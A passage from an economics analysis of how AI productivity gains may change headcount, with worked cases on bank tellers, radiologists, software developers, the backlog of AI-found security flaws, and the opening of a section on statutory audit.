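Unmet need is harder to convert into an estimate of orders. Half of the small businesses in a survey may lack proper contracts, but some of them would not pay even $50 for one. Researchers have to ask businesses what they would pay or, better still, offer them contracts at different prices and count the sales.

Experts' share of cost, which comes from firms' accounts, sometimes matters more than the exact elasticity. Suppose the evidence for a profession suggests a demand elasticity between 0.4 and 1.2, and output per expert doubles. If experts are half the cost and buyers get the whole saving, headcount falls to between 0.56 and 0.71 of its old level. The profession shrinks across the whole range, so a more precise estimate would not change that conclusion. If experts are the whole cost, headcount ends up between 0.66 and 1.15 times its old level, so the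 profession could shrink or grow. A forecast that used only the midpoint, 0.8, would predict a 13 percent decline and hide that uncertainty.

### Four reasons a profession may be growing

A profession can keep growing while AI spreads through it for reasons that lead to very different forecasts.

| Why the profession is growing | What to look for | What happens if output per expert doubles |
|---|---|---|
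| Buyers respond to a lower price | Volume rises faster where the price or the wait fell than where it did not | Headcount grows if demand is above the break-even elasticity |
| The population is ageing or getting richer | Volume rises at a similar rate whether or not the price fell | Headcount falls, then slowly recovers |
| A law or budget has raised the required volume | Volume jumps when the rule or budget changes and is flat in between | Headcount halves |
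| Capped training places have caused a shortage, and the cap has been eased | Pay and waits were high, posts stood empty, and new graduates fill them at once | Vacancies disappear first, then jobs |

The last three rows assume that buyers don't respond to price at all. In practice, several causes often operate together, and a forecaster has to estimate how much of the growth each one caused.

Ageing is the easiest to separate out, because population figures show how much it alone would have changed demand. Suppose people over 70 use six hours of a service a year and everyone else uses two. If the over-70s grow from 15 to 20 percent of the population, average use rises from 2.6 to 2.8 hours, or about 8 percent. If use actually rose by 20 percent, something else caused more than half of the increase. The same calculation works for income, although it is harder to establish how people spend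 at each income level. Demand growth from ageing and income is slow compared with a large jump in productivity. At 2 percent a year, demand takes 35 years to double.

Growth in demand that comes from a law can usually be traced to a specific date. If a government requires three lift inspections a year instead of two, the number of inspections rises by half, and so does the need for engineers. Lift owners would still not pay for a fourth inspection, though someone looking only at a chart of jobs might think customers were eager for more. Statutory audit, which companies buy because the law requires it, works the same way.

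A shortage of experts is easy to mistake for strong demand. Suppose a profession has 1,000 experts and 300 vacancies because medical schools or a licensing body limit the number of trainees. Employers complain, pay rises and every graduate finds work. If output per expert rises by 30 percent, the 1,000 experts can do all the work employers wanted done, and the vacancies disappear without anyone losing a job. If output per expert doubles, the same work needs only 650 people, which leaves a surplus of 350 even though demand has not changed. Opening more training places in response to the earlier shortage would have made the surplus larger.

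A cap also hides how strongly buyers would respond to a lower price, because the experts have no time to serve more of them. An increase in training places can reveal this response. Demand is elastic if the extra experts fill their days after only a small fall in fees or waits, and inelastic if fees have to fall a long way before they find enough clients.

Chandar writes that economists do not know what future demand for different jobs will be, or why some jobs are short of workers. The shortages could come from regulation, scarce expertise, unpleasant work or slow movement between occupations. He thinks researchers could make quick progress on the shortages with ordinary survey data. If he is right, such estimates are missing more for lack of effort than for lack of a method.

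Job figures also move for reasons that are not in the table. Brookings mentions over-hiring during the pandemic, tariffs, remote work and dependence on immigrant workers, any of which may affect exposed and unexposed occupations differently. One study in its review found that job postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and attributed the fall to rising interest rates.

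### Cash machines and bank tellers

American bank tellers are a popular example of automation that did not destroy jobs. Cash machines took over much of their work, yet banks went on employing tellers for decades after the machines arrived. Bessen, who popularized the example, reported that the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, and banks increased the number of urban branches by 43 percent.

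On those figures, the new branches did not quite make up for the tellers each branch had lost. Each branch had 13 tellers for every 20 before, and there were 1.43 times as many branches, so urban banks would have employed 7 percent fewer tellers. That is still a small drop, given that the machine took over the most common task in the job.

The growth in branches was only partly a response to lower costs. For much of the twentieth century, American law restricted where banks could open branches. States lifted many of the restrictions from the 1970s on, and Congress allowed branching across state lines in 1994. Banks then competed for customers by opening branches near them. Customers rarely paid a fee to see a teller, so the buyers of tellers' work were the banks, and their costs fell in the same period as the law loosened. It is impossible to tell from the job figures how much each change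 contributed. A forecaster who attributed all the new branches to the cash machine would have overestimated how strongly banks respond to cheaper tellers.

The popular story about bank tellers usually ends before online banking. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes the past growth in teller jobs to banks opening more branches, and says the number of branches has since been falling. According to eSkill's *Bank teller hiring in 2026*, a Federal Reserve study found 19 percent fewer branches in 2024 than in 2014. Customers who deposit cheques by phone have less reason to visit a branch, however cheaply the bank can run it.

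The number of tellers has fallen by roughly a third. BuzzFeed's *America’s Most Union-Friendly Bank Raises Minimum Wage To $15 An Hour* reported almost half a million tellers, earning a median of $12.44 an hour. By 2025 there were 339,200, earning a median of $20.69. The Bureau expects another 44,700 jobs to go by 2035. It also expects branches to need fewer tellers, because one teller can serve several locations by video and newer cash machines can issue cards and detect counterfeit notes.

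Cash machines reduced the number of tellers in each branch, but opening more branches could offset that. Online banking reduced the need for branches, so making branches cheaper no longer created much work for tellers. An elasticity estimated from 1990s data would not have predicted this, because it measured banks' demand for branches when customers still used them.

Vacancies would not have given much warning either. The Bureau projects an average of about 26,800 teller openings a year up to 2035, and expects all of them to come from replacing people who change occupation or stop working.

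## Worked case: radiology

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, said "people should stop training radiologists now". In *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (September 2025), Mousa explains why the profession looked easy to automate. Its inputs are digital, much of the work is pattern recognition, and researchers can score a model's answers against clear benchmarks. Training takes nearly six years in the UK, so if hospitals there had followed Hinton's advice, almost nobody would have qualified since about 2022.

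### Jobs, pay and scans ten years later

The United States had 38,306 practising radiologists in 2022, 12 percent more than in 2010, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. The population grew nearly as fast, so the number per 100,000 people rose only from 11.1 to 11.5. Hospitals have kept adding training places, offering 1,478 in 2026, 5 percent more than the year before (Radiology Business, *Match Day 2026*). They filled nearly 98 percent of the places in diagnostic radiology, although RT Medical's *Match Day 2026* reports 14 percent fewer applicants than at the 2023 peak.

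Pay is still rising. AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025* puts average pay at $609,684, up 6.6 percent in a year. Vacancies are harder to count because an employer and a recruiter may both advertise the same post. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist job listing analysis reveals employer patterns* covers 4,333 listings posted in the first quarter of 2026, about one for every nine radiologists.

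The number of scans has grown faster than the number of people reading them. Radiology Business' *Imaging volumes continue rising, but not all radiologists shouldering the same burden* describes a study of about 170 American practice sites over roughly six years from 2018. Scans rose by 31 percent and radiologists by nearly 24 percent. The average radiologist read 49.1 scans a day at the start and 49.4 at the end.

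On these figures, radiologists did not become more productive, so their growing numbers cannot show what happens when output per expert rises. The figures therefore don't support the optimists' claim that radiology grew because AI made it more productive. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that AI detection tools can even slow radiologists down, because someone has to work out which of the flagged findings are real.

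Counting scans may understate improvement, since scans have become harder to read. Radiology Business' *Radiologists’ inpatient workload increases significantly despite dip in disease severity* reports on a study of hospital inpatients in which CT volume rose by 19 percent between 2012 and 2023. The work credited to radiologists for CT, adjusted for each scan's difficulty, rose by almost 81 percent, or about 50 percent more per scan.

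Researchers also disagree about whether Americans are having more scans. In April 2026 the Harvard economist David Cutler and a doctoral student, Lev Klarnet, wrote that a decline in imaging had let the country manage without more radiologists. According to Radiology Business' *Harvard economist claims imaging volumes are falling, blunting need for more radiologists*, they relied on research showing flat or falling use between 2010 and 2016. The Neiman Institute, which belongs to the American College of Radiology, replied in October. Gonzalez (2026), in *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce*, summarizes its argument that Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, changed its billing codes during those years and that the use of CT and MRI has grown substantially since. The institute has a professional interest in the answer, but the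 study of 170 sites, by a different team, also shows recent growth. Cutler and Klarnet's claim may therefore hold for 2010 to 2016 but not for the present.

In the UK, hospitals need more radiologists than they can afford. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* counted the equivalent of 4,396 full-time consultants in permanent posts, 4.3 percent more than in 2024. In England, the number of complex scans such as CT and MRI rose by 9 percent in a year. The College estimates that the UK is short of 2,313 consultants, or 32 percent of the number it needs. Hospitals are not advertising all those posts, and 38 percent of departments had a recruitment freeze in 2025, twice the share in 2024. Each first-year training place has 11 applicants, so money and training capacity limit the supply of radiologists, rather than a lack of interest in the job.

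Three-quarters of UK departments use AI, most often to help interpret images. Among those using it for interpretation, 13 percent say it has reduced their workload and 15 percent say it has increased it. Nearly all the rest see no change.

### The switch from film to digital images

Radiologists became much more productive once before, when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. Mousa cites a study at Vancouver General Hospital in which output per radiologist rose by 27 percent for plain X-rays and 98 percent for CT within a year. The median wait for an X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38 for patients discharged from emergency departments, and from 84 hours to 35 for patients admitted to hospital. Between 2000 and 2008, imaging per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60 percent, and no radiologists lost their jobs.

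Mousa takes this as evidence of elastic demand. The wait for scans got shorter, so doctors ordered more of them. Whole-body CT, for example, was rare for trauma patients but became common once the results came quickly enough to use.

A rough calculation suggests that demand is inelastic with respect to waiting time, even if faster reporting caused all of the growth in orders. Waiting time halved and orders rose by 60 percent, which gives an elasticity of ln 1.6 divided by ln 2, or about 0.7 in magnitude. The larger fall in waiting time for admitted patients gives about 0.5.

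The true response was probably smaller. Scanners became faster and could show more, doctors found new uses for them, and the population aged, all of which would have raised orders even if reports had taken as long as before. But the estimate assumes that waiting times halved across the country. If many hospitals were slow to go digital, the average wait fell by less and the upper bound should be higher.

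CT is the harder test because its productivity gain was so large. CT volume had to rise by 98 percent to keep the same number of people busy reading scans. HealthManagement (2025) puts the growth of CT, MRI and ultrasound at around 1 to 5 percent a year between 2002 and 2016. At 5 percent a year, CT volume would have taken all 14 years to rise by 98 percent. At 1 percent, it would have risen by only 15 percent, and total reading hours would have fallen by 42 percent.

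Radiologists kept their jobs anyway, for several possible reasons. The gain at one hospital may not have been typical, and other hospitals went digital at different times. The number of images in each CT study also grew, which used up some of the time saved. Radiologists also spend much of their day on other work.

Waiting times have since risen, which gives a second test. Between 2014 and 2024, the time from scan to interpretation rose by 177 percent for American outpatients on Medicare, according to Imaging Technology News' *Study Reveals Imaging Interpretation Turnaround Time Continues to Rise* (2026). With a response of 0.7 and nothing else changing, orders would have fallen by about half, but they grew. CT had the steepest rise in waiting, 318 percent between 2014 and 2023 according to AuntMinnie's *Imaging exam interpretation times show sharp increase*, and doctors kept ordering more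 CT scans.

This means that something other than faster reports has been driving recent growth, and that making reports a few hours faster again may bring in few extra scans. Doctors may still respond to delays, however. The average wait was still only about a fifth of a day in 2023, which few of them would notice, whereas going digital had saved a day and a half. High demand also causes delays, so the two tend to rise together.

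The longest delays often come before anyone reads the scan. In the UK, 22 percent of patients in 2025 waited more than six weeks for a scan. AI that reads images does not shorten that wait, which depends on scanners and the staff who run them. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, estimates that the San Francisco Bay Area has 600 fewer of these staff than a region of its size would normally have.

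### Other reasons for the growth

Most of the recent growth in imaging must come from more scans for people of a given age, rather than from an ageing population, the usual rival to Mousa's explanation. *Projected US Imaging Utilization, 2025 to 2055* projects that if scan rates at each age stay constant, population growth and ageing will raise imaging by 17 to 27 percent between 2023 and 2055, depending on the type of scan. That is at most about 0.7 percent a year, and most of it comes from population growth. Recent growth at the 170 sites was almost 5 percent a year. Ageing may add more now than it will on average over the three decades, because baby boomers are reaching old age, but not enough to explain most of the difference.

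Insurance affects that number. Radiology Business' *Radiologist shortage will persist into 2055 without counteraction* reports about 0.7 CT scans per man in traditional Medicare, compared with 0.4 in Medicare Advantage, the version run by private insurers. Healthier people may choose Advantage, which would explain some of the gap, but private insurers also have more reason to refuse a scan. A small change in their rules could affect orders more than a large change in the cost of reading. Where an insurer pays a set fee for each scan, faster reading doesn't lower the price.

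Doctors also order scans to protect themselves from lawsuits and to save time. Issue Number One, a journalism project at the City University of New York, quotes Eric Christensen of the Neiman Institute, who calls imaging "a diagnostic shortcut" for emergency doctors too busy for a full examination. The British figures fit this description. The number of CT scans ordered in emergency departments doubled between 2016/17 and 2023/24, while visits per head stayed level. The College suspects that some of these scans replace a physical examination or a senior colleague's opinion.

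Mousa is partly right. For an emergency doctor, the burden of a scan is the time and risk it involves, and a quick scan is less of a burden than a careful examination. Demand may respond to that burden. But how much it responds depends on the whole process, from finding a free scanner to getting the report, and radiologists' reading speed is only one part of it.

The jobs figures also reflect limits on supply. American training places rose by a third between 2010 and 2025, but training a radiologist takes years, and more radiologists are leaving. The American College of Radiology puts annual departures at 1.1 percent in 2014 and 2.5 percent in 2022. This shortage may partly explain rising pay and longer delays.

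These explanations don't rule out elastic demand, but together they can account for the growth in jobs without it. Demand grew for reasons mostly unrelated to the cost of reading scans, while output per radiologist stayed flat, so hospitals needed more radiologists.

### Where AI already replaces a reading

Output stayed flat partly for legal reasons. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) divides imaging software into assistive tools, which require a physician to read the scan and sign the report, and autonomous tools, which do not. The maker of an assistive tool must show that the tool performs as well as those already on sale. The maker of an autonomous tool must also prove that it will reject any scan it cannot read reliably, such as a blurred image or one from an unusual scanner. A retrained model needs new approval.

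Mousa's example of an autonomous tool is IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, a task just outside radiology. Clinics may use it only on adults not already diagnosed with the disease, and it must refer patients to an eye specialist if the photographs are poor. Its maker promises to compensate clinics for its mistakes if they meet these conditions.

Many malpractice insurers will not cover a diagnosis that software makes alone. Standard contracts now often limit cover to readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, and the insurer Berkley sells a clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion". A faulty program could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed, not just the patients of one doctor. Without cover, a hospital would bear this risk itself to save a few minutes of a radiologist's time.

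Breast screening has the best evidence of reduced workload, though an earlier generation of software did not help much. By 2010, American clinicians used computer-aided detection for about 74 percent of mammograms, partly because Medicare paid $7 extra for each. A study of 43 clinics found that the clinics using it did 20 percent more biopsies but found no more cancer. Other research suggests that some radiologists trusted an image too readily when the software had marked nothing on it. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

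Modern systems have done better. Boles Blogs summarizes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned over 100,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening by one radiologist with AI support. Radiologists in the AI group did 44 percent less reading and found slightly more cancers. Later results showed 12 percent fewer interval cancers in this group. These cancers appear between screenings and tend to be more dangerous.

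With 44 percent less work per mammogram, the same radiologists could screen 1.8 times as many women. But demand for screening is fixed, because each programme sets whom it invites and how often, so reading hours would probably fall by 44 percent instead. Most of the saving comes from dropping the second reader, so most of it would not be available to American clinics, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram.

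Hospital leaders have proposed replacing radiologists with AI. In 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." Seth objects in *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* that nobody would clearly be responsible for errors, and that the savings would be small because radiologists' salaries are less than 1 percent of hospital operating costs. Both men's employers have a financial interest in the question. Katz's hospitals would save on radiologists' pay, while Seth is a radiologist at Rad AI, which sells software to radiologists and would lose customers if hospitals stopped employing them.

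MASAI supports Katz only in part, since a radiologist still read every mammogram in the trial. The results justify removing a second reader, a much smaller step than removing the only one. Seth's point about salaries is also incomplete. Cutler and Klarnet suggest that a computer's diagnosis could be a reasonable substitute in rural areas with few radiologists, where patients would gain care they could not otherwise get. They also propose letting AI handle routine scans everywhere while radiologists read the difficult ones. Seth expects AI to become capable of reading alone, but wants wider testing and clear liability first.

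### A ten-year forecast

The forecast depends heavily on how much of a radiologist's time goes into reading images. The UK census gives 48 percent. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals that found 36 percent, while a co-founder of Rad AI puts the whole process of reporting at 75 to 80 percent. The share varies with the job, since hospital radiologists also advise other doctors, teach and perform procedures, while those who work remotely mostly read.

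UK radiologists spend 48 percent of their time reading scans. If AI halves reading time over ten years and other work per scan stays the same, each scan will take 24 percent less of a radiologist's time, so output per radiologist will rise by 32 percent. Current tools have achieved much less. Rad AI says its report-drafting software saves about an hour in a nine-hour shift, which would raise output by about 13 percent.

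If the signature rule stays, a radiologist still has to read every scan. If it no longer applies to low-risk scans, AI can report those alone. Suppose low-risk scans make up half of the total but, because they are quick to read, only 30 percent of reading time. The average radiologist time per scan then falls by 31 percent, compared with 24 percent if the rule stays.

The table shows how many radiologists hospitals would need after ten years, as a multiple of the number they need now. Demand grows by 0.7 percent a year (from population growth and ageing alone), 3 percent, or about 5 percent (the recent American rate). The assumption in all three cases is that faster reading does not lead anyone to order extra scans.

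| | Demand grows 0.7% a year | 3% a year | 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signature rule stays | 0.81 | 1.02 | 1.24 |
| The rule goes for low-risk scans | 0.74 | 0.92 | 1.12 |

Dropping the rule reduces the number of jobs by about a tenth, much less than the difference in jobs between slow and fast growth in demand. The reduction would be larger if low-risk scans took up more of radiologists' time, or if AI also took over the conversations with other doctors that follow a scan.

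The outlook for jobs would improve if faster reports led to many more orders. If reports speed up in proportion to the time saved, and orders respond at the upper bound of 0.7, the top row becomes 0.99, 1.24 and 1.50. Without the rule, the gain would be smaller, because additional low-risk scans would need no radiologist. The time split can change the result about as much. If reading takes 75 percent of the day, the middle figure in the top row falls from 1.02 to 0.84.

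The UK already has a shortage of radiologists, so a fall in need would not lead straight to job losses. It has about 4,860 full-time consultants, including temporary staff, and the College estimates that it needs about 7,180. If demand did not grow and AI saved 24 percent of radiologists' time, the country would still need about 5,450. If the signature rule for low-risk scans were also dropped, it would need about 4,940, slightly more than it has now. Hospitals could still cut posts to save money before the shortage ended, as the recruitment freezes show.

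A large fall in the number of radiologists is therefore unlikely over the next ten years unless demand slows sharply or AI takes over much more than low-risk scans. The signature rule affects checking more than jobs. Under these assumptions, ending it for low-risk scans would remove about a tenth of radiologist posts but leave half of all scans with no radiologist looking at them.

Letting AI read low-risk scans without a radiologist could also affect training. In the UK, 55 percent of the radiologists who run departments worry that sending scans to outside companies leaves trainees with fewer opportunities to learn. The College suggests that these companies may be taking the simpler scans, which suit beginners. AI would take many of the same scans.

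## Worked case: software development

Software developers need no licence, and few laws require a person to read a program before it runs, so no equivalent of the radiologist's signature limits how much of the work AI can take over. In February 2026 Alphabet's finance chief told investors that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, write about half the company's code, according to The Stack, a technology news site. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software industry newsletter, puts the share at Anthropic above 80 percent.

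### Jobs, postings and pay

Total employment has held up so far. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1,905,400 American jobs for developers, testers and quality analysts in 2025, 0.5 percent more than in 2024. It expects 10 percent growth by 2035, down from the 15 percent it previously forecast for the decade to 2034. Lemire (2026) adds in *The data does not show mass unemployment* that developers made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay was slightly higher, at about $148,000.

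Job postings show changes in demand sooner. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that American postings for developers rose by almost 15 percent from late February 2025 to mid-2026, while all postings fell by 7 percent. But developer postings were still 27.5 percent below their pre-pandemic level, and the recovery may already be over. In November, *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) reported that demand for engineers at technology companies had stalled.

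The rebound is the best evidence for elastic demand. It began around the time Anthropic released Claude Code, a coding agent, and over the past year postings generally recovered most in the occupations most exposed to AI. Software's share of postings also rose in most of the large economies Indeed examined, though not in Germany or France. Postings should recover like this if AI makes software cheaper and firms respond by ordering much more of it.

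Developer postings would also recover after a slump that had little to do with AI. They more than doubled in 2022, which happened in no other field, and then fell faster than in any other, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?*. The peak came before ChatGPT existed (Pallás, 2026, *Good Night, and Good Luck*), so over-hiring and rising interest rates explain the start of the decline better than AI does. Some of the recovery may be firms resuming normal hiring.

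Spending on AI explains another part of the increase in developer postings. Jobs with AI in the title account for 37 percent of the increase between May 2025 and May 2026. Investors pay for some of those developers to build AI products, whether or not ordinary software has become cheaper, and those jobs would disappear if the investment stopped.

Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports that senior roles account for 71 percent of the same increase, while employment of developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20 percent since 2024. Pay gives no sign of a general shortage. Indeed Hiring Lab's *2025 Q4 US Tech Labor Market Update* (2026) reports that pay was rising by 2.1 percent a year at the start of 2026, the same pace as in the whole labour market.

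### More code from the same number of developers

The volume of code has grown much faster than the number of developers. A pull request on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, is a proposed change to a program that another developer normally reviews before accepting. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that agents wrote the first draft of 110 million pull requests in September 2026, about six times as many as in March. Their share of all pull requests rose from 17 percent to over 40 percent. These figures imply that the total rose from about 108 million in March to as many as 275 million in September, up to 2.5 times as many.

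This does not mean that firms are buying 2.5 times as much software. An agent may split a job into many small changes, or propose changes that nobody accepts, and GitHub's users include students and hobbyists. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that developers who use AI heavily open 52 percent more pull requests than those who use it less. But the heavy users may have been busier to begin with.

Even a reliable measure of output would not give the elasticity, since firms may want more software for reasons other than its price.

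### A forecast for developers

A forecast therefore has to cover a wide range of elasticities. Suppose a software project costs 100, with 60 going to developers and 40 to servers, management and other expenses. Suppose also that output per developer rises by half over five years, which is near the top of the range in controlled studies. Developers then cost 40 per project and AI tools add 5, so the total falls to 85.

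The calculation assumes that buyers get the whole saving. This is reasonable when a company's developers write software for its own use, because the company that saves the money also decides how much more to build. It is less reasonable for software sold by subscription, where the seller can keep the saving by leaving the price unchanged.

The table gives the number of developers after five years as a multiple of the number today. In the second row, agents also complete 30 percent of today's projects with no developer, and each of these projects costs 10 for the AI plus the same 40 for other expenses. In the third row, output per developer triples, the AI costs 10 per project, and the total cost per project falls to 70.

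| | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 | Break-even elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per developer rises by half | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 1.09 | 2.5 |
| The same, and agents complete 30% of projects alone | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 4.7 |
| Output per developer triples | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 3.1 |

Demand has to be very elastic for lower prices alone to make the profession grow. Demand growth from other causes could make up the difference in the first row. If firms wanted 3 percent more software each year at unchanged prices, headcount at ε = 2 would end at 1.07 instead of 0.92. The same growth would leave headcount at 0.75 in the second row and 0.79 in the third.

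Developers lose a larger share of projects than the 30 percent that agents working alone take over. Those projects become the cheapest, at 50 instead of 85, so demand for them grows most, and none of that growth creates work for developers. At ε = 2, buyers order four times as many of them, and software that no developer worked on makes up 55 percent of all projects.

Headcount falls less if agents complete tasks within larger projects. A bank's payment system might contain many routine tasks that an agent can finish and others that need a developer. Each task the agent takes makes the whole system cheaper, so buyers order more systems, and these still need developers. If agents complete 30 percent of the work in every project, headcount at ε = 2 is 0.84, compared with 0.65 when they take whole projects.

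### Reviewing AI-written code

Review is the usual way of checking code, and the growth in pull requests gives reviewers more to check. If the number of pull requests rose 2.5-fold while total reviewing time stayed the same, the average review would have to be 60 percent shorter. Teams can avoid this by spending more time on review, letting AI do some of it, or leaving changes in a queue. Smaller changes also take less time to read.

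Developers' own impressions of how long their work takes with AI are unreliable. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes a 2025 randomized trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced developers worked on large projects they knew well. They took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions and often had to make major changes to clean up its code. AI coding tools have since improved so much that the 19 percent figure no longer applies, but teams still need to measure the time they spend checking instead of relying on memory.

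The evidence on defects is mostly individual incidents. The Pragmatic Engineer reports signs that software quality is falling, such as a fault on Anthropic's website that annoyed paying customers and went unnoticed at the company. A few such cases cannot show that AI-written code has more defects than human-written code. That would require comparing defects per change for both, on work of similar difficulty.

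Amazon is the best-known example of a company said to have tightened its rules. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, after a series of failures on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026, the Financial Times reported that an internal email required senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denies introducing any new approval requirement for engineers who use AI. It says only one of the failures involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer wrong advice based on an outdated internal page, and that AI-written code caused none of them.

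Amazon seems to have tightened its controls somewhat. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that internal documents obtained by CNBC announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. The company's cloud division has also confirmed that Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems after an earlier incident involving an AI coding tool, though the reviewer need not be senior.

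A senior-approval rule would take up a lot of senior engineers' time. For example, a senior engineer who approves five changes a week from each of four juniors, at half an hour per change, spends 10 hours a week on approvals. If AI doubles the juniors' output, that rises to 20 hours. The company then has to hire more senior engineers, spend less time on each approval or give up part of the productivity gain.

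### The backlog of security flaws

Security flaws give a more direct measure of checking work, because researchers record them publicly and track which ones developers have fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 93,450 flaws published between 1 January and 9 November 2026. The research group Epoch AI considers it almost certain that some of the recent rise in published flaws happened because flaws have become easier to find.

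Anthropic publishes figures for each stage between finding a flaw and fixing it. Its Claude models search open-source software for possible flaws. Six outside security firms then try to reproduce each one, judge how serious it is and write a report for the developers who maintain the code. Anthropic also sends some reports directly to maintainers without this check. The table gives the totals for 2 November 2026 from Anthropic's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

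| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by a security firm | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers, out of 5,087 reported | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

VulnCheck, a security company, counted fewer fixes in the ledger that Anthropic publishes alongside the dashboard. It found 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the higher count, 629, also includes fixes that maintainers have released but the ledger does not yet record. He adds that VulnCheck sells data on security flaws, which may explain the company's harsh tone. Maintainers have fixed about 4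 percent of the reported flaws by the lower count and 12 percent by the higher one.

The backlog is growing on either count. By May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 fixes (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). Over the next five months or so, it reported about 650 more flaws a month and learned of about 100 more fixes a month. At that rate of fixing, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

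Part of the gap exists because many reports are recent and a fix takes time to write and test. But even if all 629 fixes were for flaws reported by May, about 60 percent of those early reports would still have been open in November. The true share could be lower, because Anthropic has since removed duplicates and withdrawn findings from its totals.

### Why so many flaws stay open

Reports are slow to reach maintainers because too few experts are available to check the findings. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". The outside firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the possible flaws by November, and Anthropic says limited capacity has kept it from reporting many of the confirmed flaws so far.

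But security staff do not seem to be in short supply generally. American job postings in cybersecurity fell by 26.4 percent through September 2026 (Curry, 2026, *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26.4% as AI Roles Grow*). Many people in those jobs could not reproduce a memory error in an unfamiliar program, so the shortage may be real but limited to a small specialty. It may also be that nobody has offered to pay for more of the work.

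After a report arrives, the bottleneck is the maintainers' time, much of it unpaid. An article on longform.social quotes Anthropic's account from May, in which several maintainers said they were "severely capacity constrained". Some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly to give them time to design fixes. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, describes maintainers having to examine every report to separate dangerous flaws from harmless bugs.

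Maintainers also spend time on reports that turn out to be wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 published so far, the project's maintainers had rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and not yet assessed nine, according to VulnCheck. These results can differ from the outside firms' 94 percent confirmation rate because that rate covers only the findings those firms reviewed and includes real bugs that maintainers do not consider worth fixing.

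Maintainers seem to fix more flaws when someone else has done the first part of the checking. Cornelißen's small AI search for flaws reported 120 findings to 15 projects, each with evidence that the maintainers could follow, and they have fixed 80 percent. The contrast with Anthropic's reports is only suggestive, because Cornelißen is describing his own service and 15 projects are far easier to deal with than the 680 that Anthropic has sent reports to.

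Low priority also explains some of the backlog, and delay can be sensible for minor flaws. Maintainers seem to fix serious flaws first. By May they had fixed 75 of the 530 high-severity or critical flaws Anthropic reported, or 14 percent, and only about 2 percent of the rest. VulnCheck knows of attackers using only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. But 86 percent of the serious flaws were still open, so low priority cannot explain most of the backlog of serious flaws.

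The work is small compared with the size of the profession. If each of the roughly 4,460 open flaws took 20 hours to confirm, fix and test, the backlog would take about 50 full-time developers a year to clear. The United States alone has 1.9 million people in software jobs. But very few of them know a particular project's code well enough to change it safely, and fewer still have the authority to release a new version.

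Volunteer maintainers have that skill and authority but not the time, so they meet only part of the definition of an expert overseer. A headcount forecast also leaves them out, because employment figures exclude unpaid work. Cheaper software can raise demand for paid developers, but it brings volunteers no income to hire help. AI has made flaws much easier to find, and anyone can report them for free, so volunteers' checking work can grow even if their number does not.

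## Worked cases: audit, translation and jobs with minimum crews

Cheaper software can create work for developers because most firms could use more software. Auditors, translators and airline pilots have less to gain from lower prices. The law determines how many audits take place, free software already meets most people's need for routine translation, and safety rules set the number of pilots on a flight no matter how much work each pilot can do.

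### Audits that the law requires

A statutory audit is an independent examination of a company's accounts that the law requires the company to buy. Companies need one a year whatever the fee, so the number of audits changes mainly when the rules or the number of companies change. In April 2025, for example, the UK raised the turnover limit for a small company, which usually needs no audit, from £10.2 million to £15 million. New rules can also add audits, such as audits of AI developers.

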